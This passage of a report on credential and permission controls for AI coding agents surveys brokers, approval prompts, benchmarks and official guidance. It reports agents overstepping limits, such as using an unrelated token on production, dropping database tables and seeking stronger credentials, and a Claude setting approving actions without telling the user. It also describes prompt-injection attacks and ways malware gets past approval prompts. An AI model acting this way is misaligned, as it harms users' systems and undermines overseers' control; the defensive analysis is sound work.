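Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which text from outside is meant to divert the agent. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, every expansion of what the rules allowed was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of revisions needed approval. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded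 without a defence and 0.5% with Progent, so newer models probably gain less from Progent in absolute terms.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text in a tool's output might loosen those rules. The check on expansions answers the second objection only if someone refuses the bad expansions. The first objection applies to much more than Progent. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in a review of 39 papers assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in the policy.

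Both systems also cover only the tools whose calls pass through them. Progent can run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but it then does not cover tools built into the agent, which for a coding agent may include the shell. A developer who can change the agent's code can cover those too.

### When a service's permissions are too coarse

Many services don't offer a token as narrow as the task. A calendar might let a program read and change either every event or none, so a broker can't request a narrower token. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) adds finer permissions between the agent and the service.

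In AC4A, a permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a request, AC4A works out which permissions the request needs, subtracts those the user has granted, and blocks the request if any remain. In Sharma and Grossman's demonstration, an agent with permission to read June could not read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights, but it couldn't book one until the user allowed that particular flight, and it couldn't access the user's credit card without separate permission.

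The same permissions work when an agent uses a web browser. AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it. Sharma and Grossman did this for Microsoft's Outlook calendar without help from Microsoft, which suggests that users don't have to wait for a service to improve its own permissions.

The drawback is that someone has to maintain a record of which permission each request or part of a page requires, and a redesigned page can make that record wrong. A mistake may block legitimate work or let the agent see something it shouldn't. Some sensible rules are also hard to express, such as allowing purchases only below $200. Sharma and Grossman show that the system works in two case studies, but they didn't measure how well it withstands attacks. The finer limits apply only to requests that pass through AC4A, so anyone who steals the calendar's token still gets access to the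 whole calendar.

### Protecting the broker

A broker that holds many keys is a valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets users had stored with its hosting service and advised them to replace their credentials. Moving keys to one well-protected place is still an improvement for a developer whose keys are scattered through files that every program can read. The benefit is less clear for a company that stores thousands of customers' keys together, because one break-in could expose them all.

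Where the broker runs matters even more. If it runs under the agent's own account, an attacker using that account may be able to read the broker's stored keys, or add a hostile server to its list of approved destinations and wait for it to send the token there. The references that AWS's `asm-exec` resolves have a similar weakness. A broker running under the agent's account still helps prevent accidental exposure, but to stop theft it has to run under another account, outside the agent's virtual machine or on another computer, as in Polencic's move to a remote service.

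Yu and colleagues designed SUDP to protect the broker's store and to limit misuse as well. A request in SUDP goes through three steps:

1. The agent proposes an exact operation, such as uploading a particular build to a particular site.
2. A trusted program on the user's device displays the operation. The user approves it with a passkey, which signs the operation together with a value that works only once.
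3. The broker, which SUDP calls the custodian, checks the signature, carries out the operation and returns the result.

If the agent changes the operation after step 2, the signature no longer matches. The passkey also supplies the key that unlocks the stored secrets, so a thief who copies the custodian's disk gets only encrypted data. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a related design in which hardware holds an agent's keys and a person signs limits on their use.

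Yu and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that SUDP prevents an attacker who controls the agent and the network from extracting or misusing the credential. Their implementation took 1.21 milliseconds per request, compared with 0.45 milliseconds for sending a token directly. That excludes the time a person needs to read and approve the operation, which would be far longer. To avoid constant approval requests, the user can approve a class of operations in advance, but a hijacked agent can then do anything within that class.

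The proof also assumes that the custodian is sound. An attacker who controls it while it is working can read the secrets it has unlocked. The custodian also carries out any operation the user signs, even a harmful one.

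## Asking a person before a credential is used

A broker will use a credential for a hijacked agent just as it would for any other, unless some step in the request requires a person to act. Adding such a step makes the fourth premise of the same-account argument false, because the attacker then needs something that only the user can supply. Many approval steps fall short of this, most clearly Prisma's consent variable, where the agent itself reports that the user agreed. Other steps do get their answer from the user, but the user may have little idea what they are being asked to approve.

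### Which answers software can supply

| Kind of approval | What the user does | Could a program under the same account supply the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt drawn by the harness | Presses a key or clicks | Yes, by simulating the key press or adding a saved approval |
| A fingerprint check by the operating system | Touches the sensor | No, though the system may accept a password instead |
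| A touch on a hardware key | Touches a separate device | No |

Claude Code's permission prompt appears in a terminal or an editor, and the model can't press the key that answers it. The prompt therefore works against an agent that acts only through tool calls the harness checks. It offers little protection against other programs running under the user's account. Infantino and colleagues showed that an ordinary application could answer password managers' prompts with simulated key presses, and a harness prompt is vulnerable to the same attack. A program could also avoid the prompt by adding its own approval to `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file that, according to Anthropic, users can create. Most malware would need neither method, because it can open the credential file without going through the harness.

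NoxKey's *How Touch ID Can Protect Your API Keys* explains how a fingerprint check works on a Mac. A program asks macOS for a protected secret, and macOS passes the request to the Secure Enclave. The Enclave compares the fingerprint on the sensor with the one it has stored. If they match, it decrypts the secret with a key that never leaves the hardware, and the program receives the decrypted secret. According to NoxKey, an agent cannot touch the sensor for the user.

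That is true of the sensor, but on a Mac without one, NoxKey falls back to a paired Apple Watch or the user's login password. A program can learn a password, for example from a password manager where the user has saved it. The hardware also protects only the decryption key, so the check controls when the program gets the secret but not what happens to it afterwards.

A hardware key is a small device, often plugged into a USB port, that holds a private key and can require a touch before it signs anything. Software can request a signature but can't touch the device, so a touch proves that somebody was present. But most of these keys have no screen, so the user can't see which request the touch will approve. If malware sends a request just as the user is logging in somewhere, the user expects the key to blink and may approve the wrong request.

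### What the person needs to see

Fingerprint prompts have the same gap when several agents run at once. *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents* (Kovyrin, 2026) describes moving secrets out of `.env` files and into 1Password, whose command-line tool can ask for a fingerprint before releasing anything. This worked well with one command in one terminal, because Kovyrin had just typed it. With many agents in the background, Kovyrin couldn't tell which agent had triggered a prompt, which secrets it was requesting, why, or what command would receive them, and writes that such a prompt "means nothing". Approving it also briefly opened the vaults, including secrets unrelated to the task.

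Kovyrin therefore built Agent Secret, a broker that runs on the user's Mac between the agent and 1Password. The agent asks it to run a command with particular secrets and gives a reason. Agent Secret then shows the user a prompt with the command, the folder it will run in, the 1Password account, the secrets requested and the reason. If the user approves, Agent Secret fetches those secrets and gives them only to the process that runs the command.

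A project can include a profile for a recurring task. In Kovyrin's example, the agent runs `agent-secret exec --profile terraform-cloudflare -- terraform plan`. Cloudflare manages websites' addresses and traffic. The profile specifies one Cloudflare token, the reason "Terraform DNS management" and a ten-minute limit.

Kovyrin found that the prompts also work as short status reports. Sometimes a prompt is the first sign that an agent is starting to do something the user doesn't want, and the user can refuse and redirect the agent before it gets any secret. This is a developer's account of their own tool, but the team had used it daily for months, with dozens of approvals on busy days.

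Some parts of the approval prompt deserve more trust than others. Agent Secret fetches the secrets itself, so its list of them is accurate whatever the agent intends. The stated reason comes from the agent or from a project file that the agent may be able to edit, and a hijacked agent can write a convincing one. The command is accurate but may reveal little. For example, `./deploy.sh` runs whatever that file contains, and the agent may have just changed it. *Your agents ask for secrets. You approve exactly what they get* describes Agent Secret as an approval broker and does not claim that it can contain a malicious program once the user has approved it.

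1Password has since addressed the question of which agent is asking. In its integration with Claude, each agent session gets its own cryptographic keys, and one session cannot see what the user grants to another. 1Password checks the Claude application's code signature, then relies on the application to name its sessions correctly.

### Eight secrets, one fingerprint

NoxKey's developer describes deploying an urgent fix at 11:14 one night. The work needed eight secrets, including database addresses and a deploy token. By default, NoxKey asks for a fingerprint each time a program requests a secret. The developer instead unlocked everything stored under the prefix `prod/services` with one touch, loaded all eight secrets in 12 seconds and finished at 11:17.

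Such a session lasts four hours unless the user ends it early. The deployment took three minutes, so the session could have stayed open for another 237 minutes. NoxKey limits a session by prefix and time. Until the session ends, any program can get any secret under the prefix without a prompt, whether or not the user had that program in mind.

| Method | Approvals | What another program can request afterwards without a prompt |
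|---|---|---|
| A fingerprint for each secret | 8 | Nothing |
| One four-hour session | 1 | All eight, and anything else under the prefix |
| The same session, with two secrets marked "strict" | 3 | The other six, and anything else under the prefix that isn't strict |
| One Agent Secret approval that lists all eight | 1 | Nothing, unless the user made the approval reusable |

According to NoxKey, each fingerprint check takes about 0.2 seconds, so eight take 1.6 seconds. The interruption is the bigger problem, because someone who spends five seconds reading each prompt loses 40 seconds. That is tolerable for one deployment but not for an agent that deploys all day.

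Eight prompts also protect less than they seem to, because all eight secrets end up in the user's shell, and programs started from it later inherit them without going through NoxKey. Agent Secret limits this exposure by giving the secrets to a single command, which normally exits when its work is done.

NoxKey added its "strict" setting after an accident. Three months after launch, a test script ran against production credentials because a session had loaded them and the earlier approval was still in force. No attacker was involved, and the script hadn't tried to get around any restriction. It only read data, so it did no damage. The setting lets users mark secrets that always need a fingerprint, even during a session.

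A reusable approval does less harm if it covers fewer requests. Opaque, another broker, calls such an approval a lease and applies it only to later requests that match. Agent Secret ties a reusable approval to the command, the folder, the account and the secrets, and limits how long it lasts and how often the agent can use it. With Kovyrin's ten-minute profile, a second agent might be able to repeat `terraform plan` in the same folder, but it couldn't use the approval to run a different command that sends the token elsewhere.

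### "Don't ask again"

Claude Code offers an approval with no time limit. For example, the agent might propose `PGPASSWORD=example psql -h db.example.com` to check a database, where `PGPASSWORD=example` passes the password to the database program. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code can save the whole command, including the password, as an allow rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`.

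Between November 1 and 3, 2026, the security company Apiiro searched public code on GitHub for copies of this file and found 104,185. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) describes the method in detail. Apiiro counted a value as a real secret if it matched the format of a known provider's keys, or if it was a password or token appearing with the address of a public server.

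| Where Apiiro looked | Secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of `settings.local.json` (1,122 files with secrets) | 1,379 |
| Older versions of the file, shared settings, saved agent conversations and similar places | 1,160 |
| Total, in 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

Press accounts differ partly because InfoQ reports 1,122 secrets in the settings files, when 1,122 is the number of files that contained secrets. Those files are about 1.1% of the copies Apiiro found.

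Apiiro, which sells security products, didn't try any of the credentials, so some may have expired. One organization it notified confirmed that its keys still worked. Database passwords were the largest group in the current files, with 379. The median time since someone had first committed one of these files was 217 days.

The risk grows as people approve more commands. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. An earlier search by the security company Lakera found a higher rate in a much smaller collection. *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (TechTalks, 2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 published JavaScript packages included the settings file, and 33 of those files, about one in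 13, contained live credentials.

When Claude Code first creates the file in a Git repository, it tries to keep the file private by adding the file's name to a list of files that Git should ignore on that machine. But the list isn't copied with the project to another machine, and it has no effect on a file that Git already tracks. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the file.

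Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that people had created and committed the public copies by hand. Both accounts can be true, because after a person commits the file, the agent's later commits can publish each new approval. Cherny said that Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved commands and that the team was considering a basic scan for secrets, but he gave no date.

Existing scanners would help only partly. Apiiro ran two common ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed the same 215. Scanners can miss a password after `PGPASSWORD=` because it can be an ordinary word.

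A broader rule such as `Bash(psql *)` contains no password, but it approves every command to the database program, including ones that delete tables. An exact rule is a safer permission, but it stores any password in the command. Cornelißen suggests that commands refer to a variable such as `$DB_URL`, which keeps the rule narrow and the password out of the file, though the agent can still print the variable. Anyone who finds a credential in one of these files should replace the credential first, since deleting the file leaves copies in the project's history and in other people's clones.

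### How well people review prompts

People choose "don't ask again" because the prompts keep coming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. ironPeak, which reported the settings-file leak in February, says its author would glance at a command for half a second and allow it.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer of a well-behaved agent might approve just as many.

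A test with commands known to be dangerous is better evidence. As Hyrax describes Anthropic's results, people blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue clearly lowered the rate, but fewer prompts alone wouldn't fix the problem, because even fresh reviewers missed roughly five out of six dangerous commands. The commands weren't specifically about credentials, so the rates for a prompt like Agent Secret's could be quite different, and nobody seems to have measured them.

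Still, the decline after 50 prompts is a reason for caution about asking for every secret separately. At eight prompts per deployment, a developer would pass 50 during the seventh deployment. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. That may mean people read more carefully when they see a whole task at once, although they also reject plans because they want something built differently.

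Anthropic responded by making auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, the default for most of its subscription plans. The model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. This is a large improvement on the people in the test at catching an agent's mistakes, but auto mode removes the step that required a person's approval.

Requiring a fingerprint is therefore still worthwhile for a few credentials, even where a model reviews requests for all the others. NoxKey's developer marks a secret as strict if its leak would justify getting up at three in the morning, which keeps prompts infrequent enough that a person might read them.

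## Which controls researchers and official bodies recommend

Anthropic has moved most approval decisions from people to a model. Many researchers who study agents' permissions would rather leave those decisions to fixed rules, or restrict the agent so tightly that few decisions remain. Researchers and official bodies agree on most basic controls, such as narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, but they have much less evidence on how well each one works. They disagree about approval, local controls and whose identity an agent should use.

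### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do. Between April and early June 2026, they followed citations from well-known papers, gathered 30 candidates and kept 21. For each system, they recorded how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how it catches violations while the agent runs. Some systems rely on the agent to comply, some use a second model to judge each action, and others use ordinary code.

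The designers had three main goals: to save users effort, to define policies formally, and to enforce them deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same answer. Each was a goal for 11 or 12 systems, but no system fully achieves all three. Sharma and Grossman's AC4A comes close, since users can write its policies in plain language, but it lacks a precise formal definition of its resources, and each tool supplies its own checking code, which may use AI.

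Michael and Roesner count asking the user as deterministic enforcement. The software does always follow the user's answer, but the user may approve a dangerous command. In Anthropic's test, people missed most of the dangerous commands.

None of the 21 designs comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Six proposals define no attacker, so a reader can't tell whom their restrictions are meant to stop.

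Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. Most either asked the user constantly or let a model decide. Under the Claude setting "Needs approval", a model sometimes approved an action without telling the user. In one case, Claude created an email draft and marked the request as not requiring approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to be asked every time. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser, and users could not set any permissions for that browser.

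These hands-on trials of closed products took place about six months ago, and the companies may have changed the products since. The Claude case still shows why a developer should test who makes a decision instead of relying on the name of a setting.

### Execution security and access control

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the software and operating-system layers that carry out an agent's actions, and sorted them into 17 categories by mechanism. Six papers are on access control and five on isolation, but only two are on how an agent gets its credentials. Rashidi checked each paper's title, authors and main claim against its abstract but did not repeat any experiments, so the review is a better guide to what researchers have studied than to what works.

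Rashidi traces most of the categories to four underlying faults:

- Models receive instructions and untrusted text in the same form.
- Systems check a permission once and then trust it indefinitely.
- Rules decide whether an action is allowed in general, but not whether the user wants it now.
- Researchers test defences against attacks they devised themselves.

The review also lists five gaps in the research. The most important one for anyone choosing a control is that no paper tests isolation and access control against the same attacks, so a developer can't learn from these papers whether PORTICO's temporary permissions would stop more attacks than a virtual machine. Commey's experiment partly fills this gap, because Commey ran the same attacks against several kinds of control. But Commey also wrote the attacks, which is the fourth fault on Rashidi's list.

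Researchers also haven't retested their defences with the bypasses that Chen and Lin found in real command denylists. They study outdated file checks and tampered tool descriptions separately, although in both cases an agent acts on something that changed after the system checked it. The other two gaps are mistakes in the policies and unrequested actions that the agent has permission to take. Permissions alone can't prevent these actions, but Yang and colleagues largely eliminated them by stating the limits of each task.

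*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) surveys 55 recent systems and proposes a common model for them. Older access controls assume that trusted code determines what a program will request, but an agent chooses its requests as it works. The paper describes seven problems that result from this difference. For example, a precise rule such as "send this summary to Alice" can turn into a credential that permits sending any mail. Limits on individual agents may also fail to limit the whole task, since two agents that are each allowed one purchase can make two between them.

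In Wei and Xiong's model, a user grants effects instead of access to tools. Suppose G is the set of effects granted for a task and E(c) is the set of effects that a call c could have. In simplified form, the system permits the call only if

E(c) ⊆ G

If G contains only "upload this build to the site", the system permits `deploy publish`. It blocks `deploy token`, which would disclose the token to the model's provider, even if a malicious web page has caused the agent to try to run it. Wei and Xiong prove that, under their assumptions, text the agent reads can't widen G. Such text can still influence the agent's choice within G. For example, if the user allowed a summary to go to either Alice or Bob, an attacker's text could get the agent to pick Bob.

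The proof assumes that E(c) includes every effect the call can have and that every effect passes through a check. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that the first assumption is hard to meet. It is especially hard for a coding agent, because a shell script can do almost anything the account running it can. If E(c) includes all of those possible effects, the system has to refuse most scripts, but if it includes fewer, the system may miss a harmful one.

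Wei and Xiong compared the 55 systems on five functions: granting authority, checking plans, limiting delegation, tracking data, and recording changes such as spending or expiry. No system performs all five. They haven't measured how well their model works in practice, so for now it mainly describes what a complete system would need.

### When an agent can do more than its task requires

A security team also has to find and fix excessive permissions in systems it already runs. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) compares what an agent's instructions and the organization's policies authorize (its mandate) with what the agent can do (its authority). A CVE is a public identifier for a flaw in a product. The paper recommends that teams also treat a lasting gap between mandate and authority as a vulnerability, even if every product involved works as designed. Teams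 would keep a record of the gap open until somebody narrows the agent's authority, adds a missing control or formally accepts the risk.

In one example, three developers on a team had turned off approval prompts to work faster. The agents' environments contained credentials for production databases. During routine debugging, two agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table, on production systems. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just created and intended to rebuild, so the team lost no data. But no control would have stopped the agents from deleting a table the team needed.

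Salomon and colleagues describe six recurring patterns:

- **Unsafe settings:** the agent has too much autonomy for the systems it can reach.
- **Unreviewed additions:** plugins, skills or hooks expand its authority without approval.
- **Over-broad connectors:** a connection to another service permits more than the work requires.
- **Exposed credentials:** nothing stops the agent from reading or using credentials that are too powerful or last too long.
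- **Unobserved reach:** the agent can act where nobody records enough to reconstruct what happened.
- **Collapsed environment boundaries:** an ordinary development session can reach production.

The evidence for the patterns is thin. Salomon and colleagues reconstructed the one case they describe from agent settings, session records and database logs, which they keep confidential. They say the patterns also draw on other field observations and published guidance. All three work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents, and they don't claim to show how common the patterns are. The deletion of PocketOS's database is better public evidence for two of the patterns, because an agent working in a test environment found an unrelated token and used it on production.

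Salomon and colleagues recommend that the team in the example give agents read-only production access by default, grant temporary extra permissions when a task needs them, and require separate authorization before an agent changes the database's structure. The team should then try the forbidden action from every affected setup to confirm that it fails. An alert that covers only `DROP TABLE` would still let the agents damage production in other ways.

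### NVIDIA's order of priorities

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. It lists three controls as mandatory. The agent's environment should block connections to unknown sites, writes outside the project, and all changes to agent configuration files, even those the user would approve. The last two controls keep an agent from planting commands that later run outside the sandbox.

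NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets from the agent and blocking it from reading files outside the project, but it makes neither control mandatory. Ranking them below the mandatory controls makes sense for prompt injection, because a hijacked agent that can't contact the attacker has more trouble sending out a key. It suits accidental exposure less well, because a key in the context window reaches the model's provider through a connection that has to stay open. NVIDIA lists access to secrets among the risks that remain after the mandatory controls. A developer mainly concerned about credentials has good reason to treat both recommended controls as mandatory.

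NVIDIA advises starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task requires, ideally through a broker that issues short-lived tokens. It also prefers a virtual machine to a sandbox that shares the host's kernel. NVIDIA bases the advice on its red team's experience and gives no figures for how often attacks succeed with or without each control.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The third entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers inherited and misused credentials. Descope, an identity company, quotes the entry's advice to "issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task" and to use a separate identity for each agent. Under other entries, OWASP recommends temporary credentials that expire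 immediately after use and human approval for actions that change the agent's goal.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a principle called "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task. This is broader than least privilege, because two agents with the same permissions can differ in autonomy if only one has to ask before using them.

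OWASP says it designed the entries in response to real incidents, including cases where leaked credentials let agents act far beyond their intended scope. The incidents are good evidence that the risks exist, but they don't show how much the recommended controls reduce those risks.

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises developers to run coding agents in a container, virtual machine or temporary cloud workspace, block their access to SSH keys and credential stores, and keep production credentials out of development environments. It also recommends that each change have a human owner and an audit trail showing who approved it and which tool and model version produced it.

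OWASP's cheat sheet conflicts with NVIDIA's guidance on environment variables. The cheat sheet lists them among the acceptable alternatives to storing secrets in project files, while NVIDIA wants secrets in those variables kept from the agent. OWASP's advice prevents an agent from sending a secret to the provider when it reads the project's files. But an agent normally inherits its user's variables, so NVIDIA's advice is better for an agent started from the user's shell. The encrypted stores that OWASP also suggests avoid this problem if the agent can't open them.

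In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a separate Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems.

### NIST and national agencies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still gathering views on agents' identities. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a February concept paper, asks "what constitutes a strong authentication for an AI agent?" It also asks how organizations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed. The paper requests comments on authorization, auditing and non-repudiation (having evidence that prevents a party from later denying what it did).

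NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It plans a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. It is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. The concept paper has no rule on how long an agent's token should last.

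In a report cited by Wei and Xiong, the US National Security Agency identifies authentication and authorization as open gaps in MCP, the protocol that connects agents to extra tools. Wei and Xiong also cite a measurement of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, about 41% of which offered tools without any authentication. Researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. An agent security checklist from Iternal, a vendor, refers to 2026 guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in the Five Eyes alliance. The definition it gives covers systems that make decisions and take actions autonomously, which would include coding agents.

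### The recommendations and their support

The table covers the three sets of recommendations that are specific enough to compare. The last column gives the main support for each control, including experiments and incidents described earlier.

| Control | NVIDIA | OWASP | Salomon and colleagues | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the credentials the task needs | Only the tools and access the task needs | Read-only production access by default | Experiment: Uppala's agents chose no forbidden tools once a proxy removed them |
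| Separate identity | A separate operating-system user where possible | An identity for each agent | Separate identities for development and production | General principle |
| Short-lived credentials | Tokens issued on demand | Temporary credentials for each task | Credentials issued when needed and limited to the task | General principle, and incidents in which old keys leaked |
| Isolation | Mandatory limits on writing, preferably in a virtual machine | A container, virtual machine or temporary workspace | A barrier between development and production | Experiment: Commey's scripted attacks |
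| Network limits | Mandatory | Block access the task doesn't need | Block routes that nobody monitors | Red-team experience, and demonstrated thefts |
| Human approval | Every time an action would break the isolation rules | For changes of goal and before merging code | Before actions with serious consequences | Experiment, though people missed most dangerous commands |
| Logging | No specific recommendation | A record of who approved each change | Enough evidence to trace an action to an agent | General principle, and one experiment on detecting unusual actions |

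The evidence for isolation and least privilege is fairly good because researchers removed an option and then counted how often agents or attacks still succeeded. Short credential lifetimes are supported mostly by arithmetic, which is hard to dispute because a thief can't use an expired token.

A log can't prevent the first harmful action by itself, but software can use it to recognise later actions that look wrong. Rashidi describes Agent-Sentry, which learns an agent's normal behaviour from past runs and flags departures from it. In tests, it stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful prompt injections and let 95.1% of legitimate runs through. Almost one in 20 legitimate runs would therefore need someone's attention, which could be a lot for a busy team.

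No experiment yet supports giving an AI agent a separate identity as a protection on its own. It may still be a good idea, but a company with limited time has better evidence for removing unnecessary credentials first.

### How much weight approval should bear

NVIDIA recommends requiring a new approval each time an agent asks for an exception to its isolation. It says that "allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control", because an attacker can later exploit a permission given for a good reason. For example, a user might let an agent edit a shell start-up file once, and a prompt injection could then use the saved approval to add a malicious command to it.

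Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* instead reserves approvals for exceptional decisions and relies on short-lived credentials and network rules for the rest. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed prompts become "click-through theater". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites an argument that current products make users choose between approval fatigue and uncontrolled agents.

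These positions overlap. NVIDIA also expects people to stop reading frequent prompts, so it lets an agent work freely inside its project and forbids some actions that no user can approve. Only the few actions in between should trigger a prompt. The main disagreement is over whether users should be able to save an approval. NVIDIA's ban on saved approvals is safest, but it works only if exceptions are rare. Ordinary sandboxes break so many common tools that a developer might face dozens of prompts a day, and Anthropic's test suggests that people catch even fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

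A saved approval limited to one command, folder and set of secrets, like those in Agent Secret, is a reasonable compromise for routine work. If the command runs a script that the agent can change, the approval still carries the risk NVIDIA describes. Each change to production should require a new approval.

Whether a model should review the remaining actions is harder to settle. The model in Anthropic's test caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but Michael and Roesner object that users often can't see when a model is making the decision or control what it allows. Companies could answer much of this objection by showing users every decision the model makes and letting them turn the model off for particular tools. An attacker can also try to mislead the model, which is a good reason to put fixed limits on what it may approve.

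### Whether local controls count as security

Some companies decline to call their local protections security boundaries. AWS says its add-on for agents is not one, Keycard calls its local tool a guardrail, and Anthropic told Silverfort that it trusts every process the user runs. The same-account argument is a sound technical reason to avoid the term, and a stronger name might encourage developers to leave powerful credentials on their laptops.

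NVIDIA recommends enforcing restrictions in the operating system rather than in the harness. A sandbox also restricts the programs that a command starts, so NVIDIA considers lists of blocked commands mostly redundant once a sandbox is in place. Cloudflare accepts enforcement in the harness or the network, but not in the prompt.

There is also a case for treating some harness checks as security. Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic API key, before the user confirmed that they trusted the project. The flaw received a CVE, and Anthropic fixed it. In May 2026, the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin offered prizes for attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Contestants had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and attacks that only persuaded the model to produce bad text didn't count. They demonstrated vulnerabilities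 in all three products, and one attack on Codex won $40,000.

Anthropic's two responses are consistent because they concern different attackers. A project downloaded from the internet has no access to the user's account until Claude Code opens it, so a check before that point can be a real boundary. The malware in Silverfort's test was already running under the user's account. Product makers could avoid a lot of confusion by naming the attackers each local control should stop, as Uppala did for the proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect*.

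### Whose identity an agent should use

OpenAI's guidance for businesses treats agents as "identifiable actors", distinct from the users responsible for them. OWASP also recommends separate identities, and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* claims that true least privilege is impossible without them. If an agent uses its user's account, the logs may not show whether the agent or the user deleted a file. A company also can't easily cut off the agent without locking out the user. Descope says that organizations rarely have a built-in way to revoke a misbehaving agent's access quickly.

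Most agents on personal computers still act as the user, for practical reasons. The user's tools already work, nobody has to create another account in every service, and the agent can't exceed the user's permissions on those services. One person is also clearly responsible, which OWASP's cheat sheet calls for even when an agent wrote the code.

An agent that serves many people can be safer if it acts as the user it is serving. If it instead has a single identity with enough permissions for everyone, one user may get it to do something that only another user is allowed to do. Michael and Roesner discuss this risk for customer-service agents and cite a June 2026 report that hackers used Meta's support bot to take over Instagram accounts.

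PointGuard AI's claim is too strong. A service can issue a narrow, short-lived token in the user's name, and that token limits the agent even if the agent has no identity. An identity doesn't limit anything by itself. Wei and Xiong point out that A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, lets an agent prove its identity but doesn't limit the authority another agent passes to it. A separate identity also fails to contain an agent that can find a stronger credential, as some agents in the database experiment did.

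Delegation combines the advantages of both arrangements, because the token names the agent as well as the user. The logs then identify the agent, and the company can revoke its access separately. This is probably worth setting up for a company with hundreds of agents. A developer with one agent on a laptop would gain more from removing the production credentials first.

Delegation becomes less reliable when agents pass work to other agents. Rashidi describes a formal result showing that one unverifiable agent in such a chain undermines verification for every agent after it. A service at the end of the chain may be able to identify the agent that sent the request but not confirm that the user authorized it.
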